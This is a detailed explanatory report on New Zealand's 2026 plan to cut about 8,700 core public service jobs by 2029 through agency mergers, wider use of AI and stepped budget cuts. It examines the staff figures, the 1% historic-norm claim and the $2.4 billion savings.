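# New Zealand's plan to cut 8,700 public service jobs while expanding the use of AI

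## What the New Zealand government announced in May 2026

On 19 May 2026 the New Zealand government announced that it would cut the country's core public service to about 55,000 full-time equivalent staff by mid-2029, about 8,700 fewer than in December 2025. The core public service consists of the government departments and ministries that advise ministers, collect tax, pay benefits and run the prisons. The government also planned to merge agencies and make artificial intelligence (AI) a normal tool of public administration. It expected to save $2.4 billion over four years (all sums are in New Zealand dollars unless marked otherwise).

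Nicola Willis, the finance minister, presented the plan in a speech to Business North Harbour, an Auckland business group, nine days before the annual Budget. She and Paul Goldsmith, the minister for the public service and for digitising government, gave their reasons in a joint statement published by the National Party, *Public service to be overhauled* (2026). The centre-right National Party has led a coalition government since 2023. The government faced an election in November and had little money to spend. Reuters reported that the ratings agencies Fitch and Moody's had lowered the country's outlook to negative (The Star, *New Zealand foreshadows job cuts in tight pre-election budget*, 2026). It also reported that ministers had held new operating spending for the coming year to $2.1 billion, $300 million less than they had forecast in December.

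Willis and Goldsmith argued that people and businesses lose time to fragmented services and duplicated processes, while parts of government lag behind the households and firms that already use AI every day. Goldsmith also objected to how fast the public service had grown. He said it grew from about 47,000 people in 2017 to more than 65,000 in 2023, nearly three times as fast as the labour force, and that back-office functions grew faster than front-line ones. He acknowledged that the Covid pandemic had made some of that growth necessary. The savings would go to health, schools, infrastructure, the defence force and the police.

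### The three goals

Willis wants fewer agencies. In remarks reproduced in Breaking Views NZ's *What state services can learn from Fonterra* (2026), she counted 39 ministries and departments that manage Budget money. By her figures Finland has about 12, Australia 16 and Britain 24, though she conceded that such comparisons "are not exact". She did not give a final number or a list of mergers. Agencies would propose "logical" combinations themselves, and the number of agencies would fall over three to five years.

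Her model was the Ministry for Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport (MCERT), a merger already under way that combines the ministries for the environment, housing and transport with the local government work of the Department of Internal Affairs. Chris Bishop, the minister in charge of MCERT, told the public broadcaster RNZ that savings would take years to appear (Moir, 2026, *$2.4b savings in public service job cull, says govt*).

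The next goal is to digitise both the services that the public uses and the systems behind them. The Government Chief Digital Officer would oversee the move of payroll, human resources and case management systems to the cloud, and would embed AI "as a basic expectation for all public entities", according to the speech quoted in 1News's *Thousands of public service jobs to go, major Govt shake-up announced* (2026). Prime Minister Christopher Luxon gave Moir and other reporters two everyday examples. A house buyer now goes through a convoluted process to prove identity and income, and a mother has to work out for herself which family tax credits she can get. Software could do much of both tasks. In their joint statement, Willis and Goldsmith did not say how many of the job cuts would come from AI. They listed digitisation, mergers, simpler processes and staff departures as the ways to reach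 55,000.

The third goal is to cut the core public service from about 1.2% of the population to about 1%, which ministers call the historic norm. Goldsmith described 55,000 staff as an "in-principle" target, while Willis spoke of "no more than" 55,000 and said that agencies would report their progress every quarter. To meet all three goals, the government chose a sinking lid, a spending limit that it lowers in steps. Most agencies lose 2% of their operating budgets in the first year and a further 5% in each of the next two.

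Officials had already argued for much of this. In its *Briefings to the Incoming Minister for Public Service and Digitising Government* (2026), written for Goldsmith in April, the Public Service Commission said that a decentralised way of running government, dating from the 1980s and 1990s, leaves the country with too many agencies. Many are too small to perform well or to last, and each buys its own technology. The Commission called the uptake of new technology slow and uncoordinated, and gave AI as the main example. It made no recommendation on staff numbers. Ministers had shown interest in a possible target, and the Commission and the Treasury were still preparing advice on it a month before Willis announced one.

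### How the public service is organised

According to *Government departments*, an entry in Te Ara, the national online encyclopedia, a chief executive runs each department and answers to a minister for its performance, and the minister answers to Parliament. In practice, these lines of accountability can overlap. Luxon complained that 16 ministers deal with the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment alone.

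The Public Service Commissioner, Sir Brian Roche, hires the chief executives, rather than ministers. He appoints them for fixed terms after the minister for the public service has taken the recommendation through Cabinet to the governor-general, and he reviews their performance. He also heads the Public Service Commission, which advises on how many agencies there should be and what each should do. The Commission counts the staff as well, so its figures are used to measure progress towards the 55,000 target. Since 1 April 2026 it has also housed the Government Digital Delivery Agency (GDDA), which leads the government's use of digital technology and had about 180 staff when it was created.

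The Treasury advises the government on the economy and spending, and oversees the state's financial management. Under the April arrangements, the finance minister and Goldsmith can together veto an agency's technology project if it does not fit the shared digital plan, though officials expected them to do so only as a last resort. Ministers can therefore lower an agency's budget, set its total staff numbers and block a computer system, while its chief executive has to keep services running within those limits.

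### Who counts towards the 55,000

The target is in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one full-time job, so two people who each work half-time count as one. News reports often use "headcount", but when the Commission was asked for the number of people in each department in December 2025, it replied in *OIA 2026 0078 Information request regarding headcount figures by department* (2026) that it held no such figures and measured the workforce in FTE.

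Whether the target covers a worker depends on the employer's legal form. The Cabinet Manual, in *Public service* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet), defines the public service as the bodies listed in one schedule of the Public Service Act 2020, chiefly departments and the small "departmental agencies" they host. Police and the Defence Force are also departments, but they operate under their own laws and are not listed in that schedule, as the Commission explained in *OIA 2026 0196 Information request regarding definition of a government department* (2026). Health New Zealand, which runs the public hospitals, and school boards are Crown entities, public bodies legally separate from the departments. The target therefore excludes nurses, doctors, teachers, police and soldiers. It includes prison officers and child-protection social workers because the Department of Corrections and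 Oranga Tamariki, the children's ministry, are ordinary departments.

Reports have confused this group with the agencies that the government exempted from the budget cuts. *Willis' public service cuts to save $2.4b, 8700 jobs to go* (Coughlan, Ensor and Pearse, 2026) lists the exempt agencies in full. They include Corrections, Oranga Tamariki, the ministries of health and justice, and most of the Ministry of Education. Their staff still count towards the 55,000. The Commission's published growth rates imply that Corrections, Oranga Tamariki and the Ministry of Education together employ around 20,000 FTE, close to a third of the total. If those three keep their staff, the remaining departments will have to cut all 8,700 jobs.

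The core public service is a small part of the state. According to the Public Service Commission's *Workforce size* (2026), Crown entities, police and the Defence Force together had 132,933 full-time equivalent staff in June 2026, about twice as many as the core, and the whole public sector, including local councils, employed around 477,400 people in 2025. The cut is 14% of the core public service and less than 2% of the public sector, though an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) described it as 14% of public sector jobs.

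Ministers promise to protect front-line staff, who deal with the public directly, and to cut back-office staff, who work in support, management and policy. The Commission said in its July reply on the definition of a department that government has no standard terms for these roles and no formula for sorting employees into them. Goldsmith's claim about back-office growth, and any later claim that the front line was unharmed, will therefore depend on which jobs the speaker counts as front-line or back-office.

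### The staff numbers

| Date | Core public service (FTE) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 47,000 | National Party |
| December 2023 (peak) | 65,699 | Public Service Commission |
| December 2025 | 63,657 | Public Service Commission |
| March 2026 | 64,535 | Public Service Commission |
| June 2026 | 63,912 | Public Service Commission |
| Mid-2029 (target) | 55,000 | National Party |

The 2017 figure is the least certain, because Goldsmith used about 47,000 and Willis, on the same day, about 48,000, and the Commission's quarterly series begins only in June 2023. The later figures are firm. RNZ reported 64,500 for "earlier this year", which matches the March 2026 count. Moir's report puts the peak in the 2024/25 year, but the Commission's series shows it at the end of 2023.

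The 8,700 figure is the gap between the size of the public service in December 2025 and the target, rounded up from 8,657. By June 2026 the gap had widened to about 8,900 because the workforce had grown. The workforce usually grows in the second half of the calendar year and shrinks in the first, so it is fairer to compare June with the previous June. Over that year it grew by 1,258 full-time equivalent staff, or 2%. Corrections, the Ministry of Education, Inland Revenue, the Ministry of Social Development and Oranga Tamariki each added more than 200. To reach the target, the government must reverse this growth, much of which came from work it had requested and funded, such as employing prison officers, supporting pupils with learning needs and carrying out checks on taxpayers.

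### Why reports give different numbers of agencies

Coverage of the plan puts the number of agencies at 39, about 40 or 42, depending on what people count and when. The New Zealand Government's *Budget Documents by Department* (2026) lists 43 bodies that administer a "vote", a block of spending that Parliament approves. One of them, MCERT, existed for a few months beside the ministries it was replacing. Excluding it leaves 42, the figure that Particle.news, in *New Zealand Unveils Public Service Overhaul With Job Cuts and Department Mergers*, attributes to Willis. She probably reached the 39 in her speech by also excluding three watchdogs that belong to Parliament: the Auditor-General, the Ombudsman and the environment commissioner.

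The Public Service Commission's staff figures for the year to June cover 40 agencies. Its August list of the public service, *What is the public sector*, has 39 bodies, made up of 32 departments, five departmental agencies and two boards. The Budget count is also 39, but this is a coincidence, because it includes the police and the Commission's list does not. The list had shrunk by August because the old housing, transport and environment ministries had gone. The *Public Service (Ministry for Cities, Environment, Regions, and Transport) Order 2026* created MCERT on 1 April and provided for further changes on 1 July, the day staff moved across. The number of agencies the government has abolished therefore depends on the date and on how an agency is defined.

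### Job cuts and layoffs

The Associated Press wrote that the government would "lay off nearly 9,000 workers". Willis instead spoke of natural attrition, ending duplication, streamlining back-office work and adopting digital tools faster. Natural attrition cuts jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave.

Luxon told reporters that morning that there would be job losses, some through attrition and others "over a period of time", according to interest.co.nz's *Public Service transformation*. Willis set out no plan for deciding who would go, the Associated Press noted. The next day she said that the government had not modelled the effect on the number of people claiming benefits, and that she was confident those affected would find "exciting jobs within the private sector", as 1News reported in *'We can't just stay still'* (2026). The 8,700 figure is best read as a fall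 in filled posts, an unknown share of which would come from redundancies.

### Supporters and critics

Deputy prime minister David Seymour, who leads ACT, a smaller party in the coalition, welcomed the plan but said the reduction was slower than his party had campaigned on. The New Zealand Initiative, a free-market think tank, also praised the plan in Newstalk ZB's *'We need to consolidate'* (2026).

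Chris Hipkins, leader of the opposition Labour Party, called the target arbitrary and said nobody could remove so many workers without reducing front-line services, though he did not object to better technology or a more integrated public service. In *PSA says Greens public service announcement necessary to start rebuild of public services* (2026), the Public Service Association (PSA), the main public service union, backed a Green Party promise to reverse the cuts. In *The push for a smaller public service risks coming at a larger cost*, the researchers Allen, Boston and Macaulay (2026) doubted the central assumption that fewer jobs and more AI will give taxpayers better value.

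News Wire noted in *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026) that the election of 7 November 2026 left the plan undecided, with a caretaker government in office.

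## Setting the target of 55,000 public servants

Ministers chose 55,000 in the last few weeks before Willis announced it. Officials had been working on smaller cuts, and when Goldsmith gave them the new figure they advised him to allow about two more years. The Treasury published papers on the decision in September 2026 and lists them by date in *Public Service Transformation - Budget 2026 Information Release* (2026). RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) gives the fullest account of what officials wrote, drawing on 16 documents, most of them advice from the Public Service Commission.

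### How 57,400 became 55,000

The work started with a plan to reduce the number of agencies. In August 2025 Roche was about to meet Luxon, Willis and Bishop to discuss cutting the number from 42 to between 15 and 20 over three to five years, with shared technology and much greater use of AI. He said ministers had asked him for the plan. Staff numbers, meanwhile, were forecast to grow 4% in 2026, partly because departments needed people to carry out the government's own priorities.

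On 18 November the Treasury, the Commission and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet produced a joint report on efficiency and fiscal sustainability. That month, according to RNZ, officials discussed cutting the public service to 57,400 staff, about 6,300 fewer than the December count. They warned that the public service had not shrunk by that much since the early-1990s reforms, and that the cut would put front-line services at risk. By 10 February 2026 the Treasury was advising on a staff cap for a meeting with Judith Collins, who held the public service portfolio before Goldsmith.

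In April officials were working on a target of 60,000 public servants by 2029. Goldsmith then told them to "think about 55,000 as a starting point". RNZ dates this to three weeks before the Budget, which would be early May, but Roche was already writing to Goldsmith about the figure in April, so the request probably came in the second half of that month. Measured against the December 2025 count, the change more than doubled the cut, from about 3,700 staff to about 8,700.

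Officials replied that a target of 55,000 could worsen the risks to performance. "We would advise extending the timeframe," they wrote, perhaps to 2031. From the June 2026 count, departments must cut almost 3,000 staff a year to reach 55,000 by mid-2029. With a 2031 deadline, they would have had to cut fewer than 1,800 a year. In the coalition's best period of reductions so far, from December 2023 to June 2025, the workforce fell by about 2,000 a year, and then it grew again. Meeting the 2029 deadline requires a rate about 50% higher, for twice as long.

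A 4 May paper asked Cabinet to agree to a target of 55,000 public servants by mid-2029. The government redacted most of it before release. In the remaining text, officials called the milestones ambitious and warned of "difficult choices and trade-offs". RNZ found scores of pages on why and how to cut to 60,000 or 55,000, but little detailed modelling of how departments would do it, how much they would save or what the extra AI would cost. Unless the redacted pages contain the calculation, nobody based the 55,000 target on an estimate of how many people the government's work requires.

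Job losses may also exceed the planned 8,700. Tilo (2026), in *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts*, reported that Cabinet papers pointed to more than 11,000 losses, because departments would also have to offset about 2,400 extra posts.

### Roche's case for going further

Within days of the advice to wait until 2031, Roche backed the 2029 deadline. He told Goldsmith that he was open to a lower number and that 55,000 "should be seen as a minimum". He meant that a cut to 55,000 was the least the government should attempt, to get the full value of AI as the changes took hold.

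He wrote that the target "will involve a higher risk tolerance from both ministers and chief executives". That means accepting a greater chance that something goes wrong, such as a late payment or a missed inspection, in return for a smaller organisation. He also wrote that departments would need a much more aggressive approach to AI, and that chief executives would have to find programmes to stop, which government had tried before "with very limited success". Some areas would have to lose enough staff to make room for front-line growth elsewhere. He expected a noisy public reaction and promised to defend the plan strongly, writing, "If it was my business and my money this is what I would do."

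Roche had already complained about small agencies and slow technology in the Public Service Commission's *State of the Public Service* (2025), and the Commission repeated those complaints to Goldsmith in April. The day after Willis's speech, Roche defended the target in Newstalk ZB's *'We're up for the challenge'* (2026), saying that the cuts might seem dramatic but the problem had built up over a long time.

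Roche wanted the limit in place early because he doubted that departments would change how they work without it. That reason is coherent, and his remark about past failures to stop programmes gives it some support. The usual, more cautious order is to introduce the software, see how much work it removes and then cut posts. Setting the limit first moves the risk onto services, because departments will still have to lose the staff if the technology arrives late or saves less time than he hopes.

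### Is 1% of the population the historic norm?

Ministers justified the target to the public more simply, saying that 55,000 staff would return the core public service to its usual 1% of the population. The New Zealand Treasury's *Fiscal Strategy* (2026), published with the Budget, likewise refers to restoring staff numbers to "historic norms".

Allen and colleagues call the basis for the 1% figure unclear "at best" and doubt that it fits the country's experience since the 1890s. They give staff numbers for 1985 and 1995. Farrar's (2026) blog post in favour of the cuts, *Government to trim 8,700 public servants*, gives ratios for other years. Readers can test the claim against these figures and the Commission's counts.

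| Year | Staff | Population | Staff as share of population | Source for staff or share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 88,000 | 3.3 million | 2.7% | Allen and colleagues |
| 1993 | – | – | 1.00% | Farrar |
| 1995 | 35,000 | 3.67 million | 0.95% | Allen and colleagues |
| 2000 | – | – | 0.75% | Farrar |
| 2009 | – | – | 1.04% | Farrar |
| 2017 | 47,250 | 4.8 million | 0.98% | Public Service Commission |
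| December 2025 | 63,657 | 5.3 million | 1.20% | Public Service Commission |
| Mid-2029 (target) | 55,000 | 5.5 million (projected) | 1.00% | National Party |

The 1985 figure is weaker evidence against the government's claim than it appears, because the public service then did different work. Departments ran forests, coal mines, power stations and construction projects. Under the State-Owned Enterprises Act 1986, the government turned these trading operations into companies, most of them in 1987. A forester who moved from the Forest Service to the new Forestry Corporation was no longer a public servant. The companies also laid off many workers, so the fall from 88,000 to 35,000 combines real job losses with changes of employer. The 2.7% is therefore not evidence that today's public service is small.

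The evidence for the claim is still weak in the years after the companies had left, which are a fairer test. The ratio fell to 0.75% in 2000 and had climbed back above 1% by 2009. It then stayed close to 1% until 2018, on Farrar's figures. A cap was in force for most of that steady period. John Key's National-led government limited staff in core government administration to 38,859 positions in 2009 and lowered the limit to 36,475 in 2012, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Return of the 'consultocracy'* (2023). Cabinet agreed to remove the cap in May 2018, according to the Public Service Commission's *Information request regarding contractors and consultants* (2026). So the "norm" resulted in good part from an earlier government's decision to hold numbers down.

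Smaller changes in who is counted as a public servant have continued. The workforce grew by 1,357 in the year to June 2017, largely because the Department of Corrections took Mount Eden Prison back from Serco, a private contractor. The prison's officers did the same work as before, but were now counted because the state employed them. The Security Intelligence Service joined the count in 2018 with 326 staff. In 2022 some Ministry of Health staff left the count when they moved to the newly created Health New Zealand.

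Public servants made up about one per cent of the population in the decade before 2018, and in occasional earlier years such as 1993. That share is a poor guide to how many the country needs. In *An overview of the shape and size of the Public Service* (2022), the Public Service Commission told the last government that it was difficult to say what the right size should be, because staffing depends on government priorities, population change and unexpected events.

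### Which population to use

The target of 55,000 public servants is 1% of a population of 5.5 million. The Public Service Association traced that population figure to a projection for 2029 by Stats NZ, the statistics agency, in *Nicola Willis sets out reckless plan to savage public services* (2026). New Zealand currently has 5.3 million people, so 55,000 staff is 1.04% of the population, and 1% would be 53,000.

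Every 100,000-person change in that projection changes the 1% figure by 1,000 jobs, and migration makes New Zealand's population hard to forecast. But Willis set the target as a fixed number of jobs to reach by July 2029, not as a share of the population, according to Global Government Forum's *New Zealand government announces plan to cut nearly 9,000 public service jobs* (2026). If the population grows faster than Stats NZ expects, departments will have to serve the extra people without extra staff. Population growth would also lower the ratio without any cuts. If the workforce stayed at its December 2025 size, it would fall from 1.20% of the population to 1.16% once there were 5.5 million people.

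Supporters of deeper cuts prefer to compare raw staff numbers. The Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group, called 55,000 "the halfway mark, not the finish line" and argued that the 47,000 staff of 2017 should be enough now, according to 1News' *Election-year clash over job cuts*. In a population of 5.5 million, 47,000 staff would be 0.85%, well below the level ministers call normal. The government's target would leave more public servants than the 52,628 employed in June 2019, but fewer than in June 2020.

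### Why the public service grew between 2017 and 2023

Willis told her Auckland audience that staff numbers had "exploded" from 47,250 to 65,700 under Labour, a rise of 39%.

| Date | Staff (FTE) | Change since previous row | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 47,252 | – | Mount Eden Prison returns to state management |
| June 2018 | 49,730 | +2,478 | Oranga Tamariki, Corrections and Justice expand |
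| June 2019 | 52,628 | +2,898 | Population growth; more staff for digital services |
| June 2020 | 57,149 | +4,521 | Government priorities, Covid, a cattle disease, two royal commissions |
| June 2021 | 61,097 | +3,948 | About half Covid, 40% other government priorities |
| June 2022 | 60,381 | −716 | Health staff start moving to Health New Zealand |
| June 2023 | 63,117 | +2,736 | Technology and information staff grow fastest |
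| December 2023 | 65,699 | +2,582 | Labour leaves office in November |

The government blames a hiring spree after Labour removed the staff cap. Willis said that most of the growth was in the back office, "with ballooning costs for policy analysts and consultancy invoices". Human Resources Director's *New Zealand to axe 8,700 jobs in massive public service overhaul* puts the increase after the cap's removal at around 46%, which is higher than Willis's figures imply and may refer to a narrower group of staff. The free-market case against the growth of the public service predates the coalition. *Public Service Bloat* (Wilkinson, 2023), a research note for the New Zealand Initiative, found that the public service grew by 28% between 2017 and 2022, while total employment grew by 12%.

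Labour's leaders have spent more effort attacking the cuts than defending the growth. Hipkins said in May that the government was making New Zealanders pay for tax cuts for tobacco companies and property speculators. The most detailed explanation from Labour's time in office is the one that the Public Service Commission wrote for him in May 2022, when he was minister for the public service. It gave four causes:

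- a growing population that needed more front-line services
- the response to Covid
- Labour's reforms in housing, child poverty, climate, planning law and health
- a decision to employ people directly and rely less on contractors and consultants

The Public Service Commission could account for many of the new posts. In the year to June 2021, the Covid posts included 440 case managers at Work and Income (the benefits service), 260 people running quarantine hotels and 235 customs officers. Another 330 posts went to Oranga Tamariki and 150 to advice on climate change and planning reform. *NZ Initiative research note on the size of the Public Service workforce*, the Commission's response to Wilkinson, gives much the same explanation but puts more weight on building up the service's skills.

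Each account explains part of the growth. If staff numbers had only kept pace with population, they would have reached about 52,000 by the end of 2023, so population explains a little over a quarter of the increase. The rest came from decisions to add staff. Most of these extra staff went to large departments that deal with the public. Six of them, led by the Ministry of Social Development, accounted for 69% of the growth to 2021, while Inland Revenue shrank by almost 1,300 staff over the same period.

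Willis's complaint about policy analysts is hard to support. They stayed at about 6% of the workforce, and managers at about 12%, so both groups grew only in step with everyone else. The evidence better supports her wider point about the back office. The Commission told Hipkins that most of the growth was in front-line jobs, but the examples it named (case workers, customer service staff, social workers and prison officers) account for 2,210 of 13,845 new posts. An appendix to the same briefing attributes a third of the previous decade's growth to "information professionals", a category that covers planning, data analysis and service design as well as some operational work. That group grew by another 11% in the year to June 2023. Without an agreed definition of front-line work, neither side can prove where most of the growth occurred.

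Whether Willis's claim about consultants holds also depends on the year. Contractors and consultants accounted for 13.4% of workforce spending in 2017/18 and about 10% in 2020/21, which supports Labour's claim to have replaced them with employees. The share rose to 14.5% the next year, while the permanent workforce stayed large.

The government's strongest evidence is that the public service grew further as the pandemic emergency passed and much of its funding ended. Three-quarters of the growth had taken place by June 2021, and the Commission had described the Covid posts as short-term, but by the end of 2023 there were 4,600 more public servants than in mid-2021.

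### A staff cap or a tighter budget

When Willis took over the public service portfolio in November 2023, officials advised her in the Public Service Commission's *Achieving Fiscal Savings and Reducing Spend on Contractors and Consultants* (2023) that staff numbers rise mainly because ministers increase budgets. When ministers fund a new service, the department hires people to run it. The officials thought the most effective way to shrink the workforce was to give departments less money and let chief executives propose how to manage, with ministers deciding which services to reduce. In another briefing, quoted in the Public Service Association's *Nicola Willis urged to heed sensible advice of the Public Service Commission* (2024), the Commission advised against "blunt instruments (i.e. caps or hiring freezes)".

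Officials repeated the argument as the government developed the new target. They accepted that a cap clearly signals intent, but warned that "a cap-only approach" could lower the quality of services and lead to regulatory failures. They again preferred to control spending. A department under a cap may, for example, leave posts empty wherever people happen to resign, including among its inspectors. If it still has money, it can pay contractors to do the missing work or, as Victoria University of Wellington points out, reclassify jobs without removing them.

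Britain has tried limiting both staff numbers and budgets. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, argues in *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) for limiting "pounds not people". Jeremy Hunt, then finance minister, imposed an immediate cap on civil service numbers in 2023, but the civil service kept growing. The Labour government lifted the cap after the 2024 election and set savings targets for administrative budgets. Growth slowed from 3.8% to 1% in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

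This is stronger evidence against caps than for budgets. The institute itself attributes the British slowdown to a fall in recruitment, probably because several departments had frozen hiring, which is another blunt method. Numbers rose by 3,490 in the latest quarter, and the savings targets are too new to judge.

Ministers also have a reason from recent experience to want more than a budget limit. The coalition began in 2023 by seeking savings of 6.5% or more from many agencies. The workforce fell for a year and a half and then recovered. In March 2026 it was 64,535, slightly more than in September 2023, the last count before the coalition took office. Officials could reply that this supports their case, because the same ministers were paying for more prison officers and learning support. A staff target at least makes that contradiction visible each quarter, and a minister who wants to add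 300 people to one department must now cut as many elsewhere.

The government adopted both a limit on staff and progressively lower limits on most operating budgets. This partly answers the officials' objection to a staff cap on its own, because a department that replaces employees with contractors must still pay the contractors from a shrinking budget. The staff limit also means that departments cannot avoid losing posts by finding savings elsewhere, such as by giving up office space. The combination works less well for departments that ministers have exempted from the budget cuts, since they face only the staff limit, which is close to the approach officials warned against.

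## Cutting agency budgets to save $2.4 billion

Every government agency has a baseline, the yearly operating funding it receives unless ministers decide otherwise. The sinking lid took 2% off most baselines on 1 July 2026, when the 2026/27 financial year began. Further cuts of 5% each are due in July 2027 and July 2028. The cuts are permanent, so each one saves money every year.

*Budget 2026 at a glance* (Dexter and Jancic, 2026) reported that agencies decide where to cut. The percentages apply only to an "eligible base of discretionary spending", according to the New Zealand Treasury's *Summary of Initiatives* (2026), the Budget document that itemises spending and savings. The Treasury does not publish each agency's base, but it can be estimated from its savings figures. The Ministry of Social Development's base is about $1.9 billion, which cannot include the pensions and benefits the ministry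 pays, because they cost tens of billions a year.

The 2% cut has not always meant fewer staff. The Ministry for Primary Industries took its $13.2 million a year from contracts, property, digital services and support functions. The Ministry for Women saved $200,000 a year by ending its contribution to a gender pay taskforce. In transport, some of the saving was money no longer needed, such as funds left over from drug and alcohol assessments that cost less than expected. That saving falls from $8.3 million in the first year to $1.3 million a year afterwards. An agency can return leftover money only once, so it will have to meet more of the 5% cuts from work it still does.

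### Which agencies are exempt

Ministers exempted law and order, health, schools, defence, intelligence and child protection from the budget cuts, but the Treasury confirms in a footnote that the core departments in these areas still face the staff target. Some other bodies will have their budgets cut even though their employees were never included in the staff count.

| | Staff count towards 55,000 | Staff do not count |
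|---|---|---|
| **Budget cut** | Inland Revenue, Social Development, Conservation and most other departments | Bodies funded through departments, such as RNZ, the national museum Te Papa, the Symphony Orchestra and the Tertiary Education Commission |
| **Budget exempt** | Corrections; Oranga Tamariki; the ministries of Health, Defence, Justice (except its Treaty settlements office) and Education (except tertiary); Crown Law; the Education Review Office; the Serious Fraud Office; both intelligence agencies; the family violence board | Police; the Defence Force; the Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts laws |

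On 19 May, Willis and Goldsmith sent letters about the overhaul to the ministers whose agencies faced cuts and also to the ministers for Corrections, Oranga Tamariki and Defence, according to the Treasury's list of released papers.

### What the cuts do to a $100 million agency

An agency with an eligible baseline of $100 million ends up with $88.4 million if the Treasury applies each percentage cut to what the previous cut left, or $88 million if it applies each one to the original $100 million.

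| $ million | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts compound | 100 | 98.0 | 93.1 | 88.4 |
| Each cut applies to the original sum | 100 | 98.0 | 93.0 | 88.0 |
| Original-sum method, after inflation | 100 | 94.3 | 88.3 | 82.0 |

The Treasury's totals match cuts calculated as percentages of the original budget. It expects the 2027 and 2028 cuts each to save $393 million a year, whereas the second would save slightly less if it were calculated from the already reduced budget. It also describes the full reduction as "up to 12 per cent", which is the sum of the 2, 5 and 5 per cent cuts.

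Inflation makes the cut deeper because New Zealand fixes agencies' baseline funding in dollars and does not automatically raise it with prices or demand. An agency whose costs go up must absorb the increase or ask for more money in a later Budget, according to the New Zealand Treasury's *2026 Budget Economic and Fiscal Update* (2026).

The New Zealand Council of Trade Unions (NZCTU), a federation of 32 unions, estimates that the three cuts will total 18% in real terms by 2029. The NZCTU's *Workers’ Analysis of Budget 2026* (2026) does not state the inflation rates it used, but its yearly figures imply a little under 4% in the first year and under 2% in each of the next two. The last row of the table uses those rates, which are close to the Treasury's May forecast that inflation would fall from 4% in mid-2026 to 1.6% a year later. The Reserve Bank expected inflation to stay higher for longer,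 which would make the real cut larger.

The 18% figure also applies only to agencies that get no extra money. Some do get more, including Inland Revenue, which received money in the same Budget to chase tax debts. Consumer prices are also an imperfect guide to the costs of an organisation that spends mostly on salaries. Public service wages rose by only 1.3% in the year to June 2026, according to the Public Service Commission's *Wage trends* (2026). If an agency's costs rose at that rate for three years, its real cut would be about 15%.

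Neither figure allows for extra work. The Treasury expects about 125,000 more people to be drawing the state pension by 2029/30, and the Ministry of Social Development will have to process their payments with a smaller administrative budget.

The NZCTU also gives a larger figure for "some agencies", a real cut of 27.4% since 2024. This includes the coalition's first round of savings, which the unions count as 7%, although the actual cuts ranged from 6.5% to 7.5%. The figure applies only to agencies that took every cut in full.

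### Where the $2.4 billion comes from

The New Zealand Treasury's *Budget at a Glance* (2026) attributes $424 million of the total to the 2% cut and about $2 billion to the two 5% cuts. Both sums cover the four years to June 2030. The 2% cut saves money in all four years, the 5% cut in 2027 saves money in three, and the 5% cut in 2028 saves money in two.

| $ million | 2% cut | 5% cuts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
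| 2026/27 | 106 | – | 106 |
| 2027/28 | 106 | 393 | 499 |
| 2028/29 | 106 | 786 | 892 |
| 2029/30 | 106 | 786 | 892 |
| **Four years** | **424** | **1,965** | **2,389** |

The 2% column spreads the $424 million evenly, though the real amounts vary slightly each year. Interest.co.nz reported that Willis described the savings as averaging $597 million a year. The average is correct, but no single year matches it. The saving is small at first and reaches almost $900 million a year once all three cuts apply.

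The eligible baselines total about $5.3 billion if $106 million is 2% of them, but about $7.9 billion if $393 million is 5% of them. The Treasury's breakdown by agency explains the difference.

| $ million over four years | 2% cut | 5% cuts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Development | none | 470.0 | 470.0 |
| Inland Revenue | 63.2 | 197.1 | 260.3 |
| Business, Innovation and Employment | 54.6 | 170.6 | 225.2 |
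| Primary Industries | 52.8 | 164.5 | 217.3 |
| MCERT | 35.4 | 125.7 | 161.1 |
| Education (tertiary only) | 37.6 | 121.6 | 159.2 |
| Conservation | 37.7 | 118.1 | 155.8 |
| Culture and Heritage | 36.5 | 113.5 | 150.0 |
| Foreign Affairs and Trade | none | 142.8 | 142.8 |
| 14 other agencies | 105.9 | 340.9 | 446.8 |
| **Total** | **423.7** | **1,964.8** | **2,388.5** |

Three agencies face both 5% cuts but not the 2% cut: Social Development, Foreign Affairs and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which is among the 14 others. Their savings imply combined baselines of about $2.5 billion, which accounts for nearly all the gap.

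The Treasury gives no reason for sparing them. The Ministry of Social Development contributed other savings to the same Budget, including $54.6 million that the NZCTU attributes to automated decisions, but the Treasury does not link those savings to the ministry being spared. Foreign Affairs may also avoid the 5% cuts. Dexter and Jancic reported that Willis disagreed over its place on the list with Winston Peters, the foreign minister and leader of New Zealand First, another party in the coalition.

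Some of the savings have little to do with public servants. In tertiary education, they include lower tuition subsidies from January 2028, and some of the culture ministry's savings come from the orchestra, the ballet and other bodies it funds.

### Savings per job

The $2.4 billion saving covers four years and equals about $275,000 for each of the 8,700 jobs. In 2029/30, with all the cuts in force, the saving is about $102,500 a job, which is close to the average public service salary. According to the Public Service Commission, the average in June 2026 was $105,100 and the median was $91,900.

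The comparison also works over the whole period, assuming departments remove the 8,700 posts at an even pace between mid-2026 and mid-2029 and salaries do not change.

| | Average number of posts gone | Salaries saved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | 1,450 | 152 |
| 2027/28 | 4,350 | 457 |
| 2028/29 | 7,250 | 762 |
| 2029/30 | 8,700 | 914 |
| **Four years** | | **2,286** |

That is 96% of the government's figure. At the median salary, the total would be $2.0 billion. Both totals leave out superannuation contributions, overtime and office costs, so removing a post actually saves somewhat more.

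The $2.4 billion comes from cutting the budgets of departments that are not exempt, and is not simply the pay of 8,700 people. An exempt department keeps its budget when it loses staff, so removing a post at Corrections adds nothing to the total. If Corrections, Oranga Tamariki and the Ministry of Education keep their roughly 20,000 staff, the other departments must lose about a fifth of theirs while their budgets fall by 12% at most. In that case, the salaries saved by 2029/30 would cover the entire budget cut, with a little left for rising costs. If many of the lost posts come from exempt departments instead, the others will have to save more on programmes, contractors and property.

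### Redundancy pay and new technology

The $2.4 billion appears to be the savings before subtracting the cost of making the cuts. The Treasury's entry for the 5% cuts lists savings from merged back offices, less property, smaller programmes and fewer staff, but has no line for redundancy pay or new technology.

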